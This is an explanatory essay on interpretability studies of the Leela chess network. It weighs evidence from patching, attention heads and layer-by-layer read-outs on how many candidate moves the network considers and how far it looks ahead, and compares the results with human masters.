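The log odds also don't show which move's score changed, which the fair test requires us to know. A's log odds could rise because A's score went up or because B's went down. The most likely explanation is still that spoiling B's follow-up lowered B's score, because that square plays no part in line A.

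A more serious problem is that the graphs show averages over groups of puzzles. The network could work out only line A in half of the puzzles and only line B in the other half, and the averages would still show an effect for both. Ruling this out would require counting the puzzles in which both effects occur.

The attention head in layer 12 is some further evidence that the network considers two lines. It appeared to connect each line's follow-up square with the first square of the same line, and to pass little information between the lines. If it does this for both lines in one puzzle, the network processes them in parallel, because one head in one layer handles both.

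Cruz also wanted to test puzzles in which two different first moves each force checkmate. None of the roughly four million Lichess puzzles qualified, so Cruz made some by hand. In these puzzles, the head also connected squares from different lines, which could mean that the network compares the lines. But these are a few artificial positions, and Leela sometimes chose neither checkmate.

This is the best evidence so far that Leela's network has more than one candidate in some positions. Other moves could still hold up to 40 per cent of the probability, and the experiment did not test whether their consequences mattered.

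### How the results vary with the position

The evidence of look-ahead is stronger in some kinds of position than in others. Cruz sorted the single-line puzzles by where the moves land. The square of the player's follow-up move mattered most when the opponent's reply captured the piece that had just moved and the player then moved somewhere else. It mattered less when all three moves landed on different squares, and least when the player's follow-up captured the piece the opponent had just moved.

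The attention heads followed a similar pattern. Patching one head in layer 12 had a large effect in the first kind of puzzle, lowering the log odds by 0.73, but no single head had a strong effect in the other two kinds. The same layer 12 head was also more important in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in that layer was more important in lines that do not.

Look-ahead is easier to detect after sacrifices than in other positions, which would complicate any count of candidates. The same methods, used on a mixture of positions, might find more candidates after sacrifices even if the network considered no more moves there. A low count in other positions could mean that the network examined fewer moves, or that it spread the calculation over many attention heads.

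Cruz also traced look-ahead further along a single line. The player's third move, at the fifth ply, had a noticeable effect in most groups. The fourth, at the seventh ply, had a small effect and seems to be near the network's limit. Gobet's masters looked 5.0 plies ahead on average, though some lines were much longer. The network's lines therefore seem about as deep as a master's typical line, which makes comparing their breadth more reasonable.

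### Move preferences after each layer

In a 2025 paper, revised in autumn 2026, Sandmann and colleagues read out the network's move probabilities after each of its 15 layers, which they number 0 to 14. Their method, the logit lens, takes the activations after a chosen layer, sets the contributions of all later layers to zero and passes the result to the network's normal output stage.

The moves improve unevenly with depth. In a tournament between these read-outs, the rating was 993 after layer 5 and 1,082 after layer 10, then rose to 1,356 after layer 12 and 2,268 for the full network. The preferred moves through most of the middle layers are therefore those of a weak player.

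Sandmann and colleagues also examined 10,000 positions from computer games. The median entropy of the move probabilities changed little from layer to layer, although entropy varied widely between positions at every layer. The entropy form of the effective number, N₁, depends only on entropy, so its median must also have stayed fairly stable.

The ranking of the moves changed much more. Kendall's τ measures how closely each layer's ranking matches the final one, from 1 if the two are identical to −1 if one is the reverse of the other. It was negative in the early layers, stayed low until around layer 12 and then rose sharply. The network spreads the probability about as widely throughout, but over different moves. In its preferences, at least, it does not usually start with a long list of moves and gradually shorten it.

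In one puzzle, where the solution is a knight sacrifice, eight different moves rank first at some stage. Most of the early top-ranked moves are captures. The knight move rises to first after layer 6, drops below a queen check after layer 9 and returns to first after layer 11. It then drops below a rook move after layer 12, but ranks first at the end.

This resembles the way players return to a candidate they have left. But the probabilities show only that the knight move's score rose and fell relative to the others. De Groot counted a new episode only when a player worked out something new about the move, and the probabilities do not show whether the network did so each time.

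### The effective number in one puzzle

In another puzzle that Sandmann and colleagues print in full, Black has 32 legal moves and wins by checking with a bishop on h2. White's king captures the bishop, and then a black rook that the bishop had been blocking captures on c6. The last column of the table is newly calculated from their probabilities for all 32 moves, using the sum-of-squares formula N₂.

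| Stage | Bishop to h2 | Rook captures on e3 | Rook to e5 | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.1% | 15.4% | 0.5% | 2.8 |
| After layer 3 | 0.3% | 86.8% | 0.4% | 1.3 |
| After layer 5 | 1.8% | 76.4% | 9.3% | 1.7 |
| After layer 7 | 16.5% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 2.8 |
| After layer 8 | 23.4% | 50.5% | 21.7% | 2.8 |
| After layer 11 | 23.2% | 31.8% | 35.1% | 3.6 |
| After layer 12 | 51.2% | 5.7% | 35.9% | 2.5 |
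| After layer 13 | 67.0% | 3.6% | 3.3% | 2.2 |
| Output | 92.87% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.2 |

After layer 8, for example, the squares of the three largest probabilities add up to 0.234² + 0.505² + 0.217² = 0.357, and 1/0.357 is 2.8. The other 29 moves add almost nothing to the sum.

The effective number of candidates in the middle layers is about three, close to the 3.2 moves that Gobet's masters examined in position A. This agreement means little, because the network can evidently reach a similar figure without calculating anything. The number is already 2.8 at the input, before any information has passed between squares, and a pawn move has 57.5 per cent of the probability there.

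The read-out after layers 7 and 8 probably also comes too early to reflect much look-ahead. In the patching experiments, information about the follow-up move was still on that move's square around layers 10 and 11, and only then moved to the square of the first move. The read-out calculates a move's score from the squares where it starts and lands, so it would mostly miss this information before layer 12. In this puzzle, the probability of the winning move rises from 23 to 51 per cent at that layer. The three moves that share the probability earlier may simply be moves that look plausible.

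The choice of formula matters as well. The entropy form gives 3.6 after layer 8 and 1.6 at the output.

A single puzzle would prove little even without these problems. The same calculation for ten other puzzles in the appendix gives effective numbers from 1.8 to 7.1 after layer 7, and from 1.3 to 5.2 at the output. With the bishop puzzle included, the median is 2.8 after layer 7 and 2.2 at the output. Between these two points, the effective number fell in all six puzzles that the network solved and rose in four of the five that it got wrong. Sandmann and colleagues chose these puzzles as case studies, so the figures are weak evidence about chess positions in general.

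### Solutions that disappear from the output

The five failures are what Sandmann and colleagues call forgotten puzzles, in which the correct move has the highest probability after some intermediate layer but not in the final output. They collected 8,648 such puzzles. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of them, and in 68.3 per cent the network plays a quiet move instead.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on these puzzles. The follow-up square again had an unusually large effect, and a probe predicted the follow-up move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on puzzles the network solved. The network therefore seems to work out the consequences of a move it then rejects, as human players often do.

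In one of these puzzles, a queen sacrifice forces checkmate on the next move. The sacrifice has a probability of 88.3 per cent after layer 12 but only 5.8 per cent at the output, where most of the remaining probability goes to two quiet queen moves and a quiet rook move. When Sandmann and colleagues removed the single connection from the follow-up square in the layer 12 head, the sacrifice fell from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent, so even its small final probability depended partly on the follow-up move. A count that included only moves above 10 per cent would have missed the sacrifice, even though the network had calculated it.

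Sandmann and colleagues attribute the rejections to a learned preference for safe play in the last layers. They tested this by changing the activations after layer 13 so that the network placed less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, but it also failed some puzzles it had previously solved, so the preference is useful in other positions.

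The training target does not explain the rejections. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that supplies this target, and it gave the correct move 93.1 per cent of its visits on average. A low output probability can therefore reflect a general tendency of the network rather than a bad result for that move.

Forgotten puzzles could contain two candidates, but the experiments followed only the correct line. The network may also calculate what follows the quiet move it plays, and so compare two calculated moves, or it may favour the quiet move on general grounds and calculate only the correct one. Repeating the patching experiment on the quiet move's continuation would help to distinguish these cases.

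### What a direct count would need

None of these three studies tested the network and human players on the same positions, so their results can't be compared directly with think-aloud protocols. Lin and colleagues studied a newer Leela network, but they used a measure that applies to squares of the board, not to base moves. In the related-work section of their revised paper, Sandmann and colleagues discuss look-ahead in chess and planning in Sokoban but mention no count of candidates in a chess network.

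An experimenter could produce such a count with existing methods by extending Cruz's test to four or five base moves and reporting how many of them respond in each position before averaging.

The main practical difficulty is finding suitable positions. Only about one Lichess puzzle in 6,700 met Cruz's conditions, and requiring more lines of similar probability would leave even fewer. The lines may not need similar probabilities, since the queen sacrifice was affected by a change in its continuation even though its probability was only 5.8 per cent.
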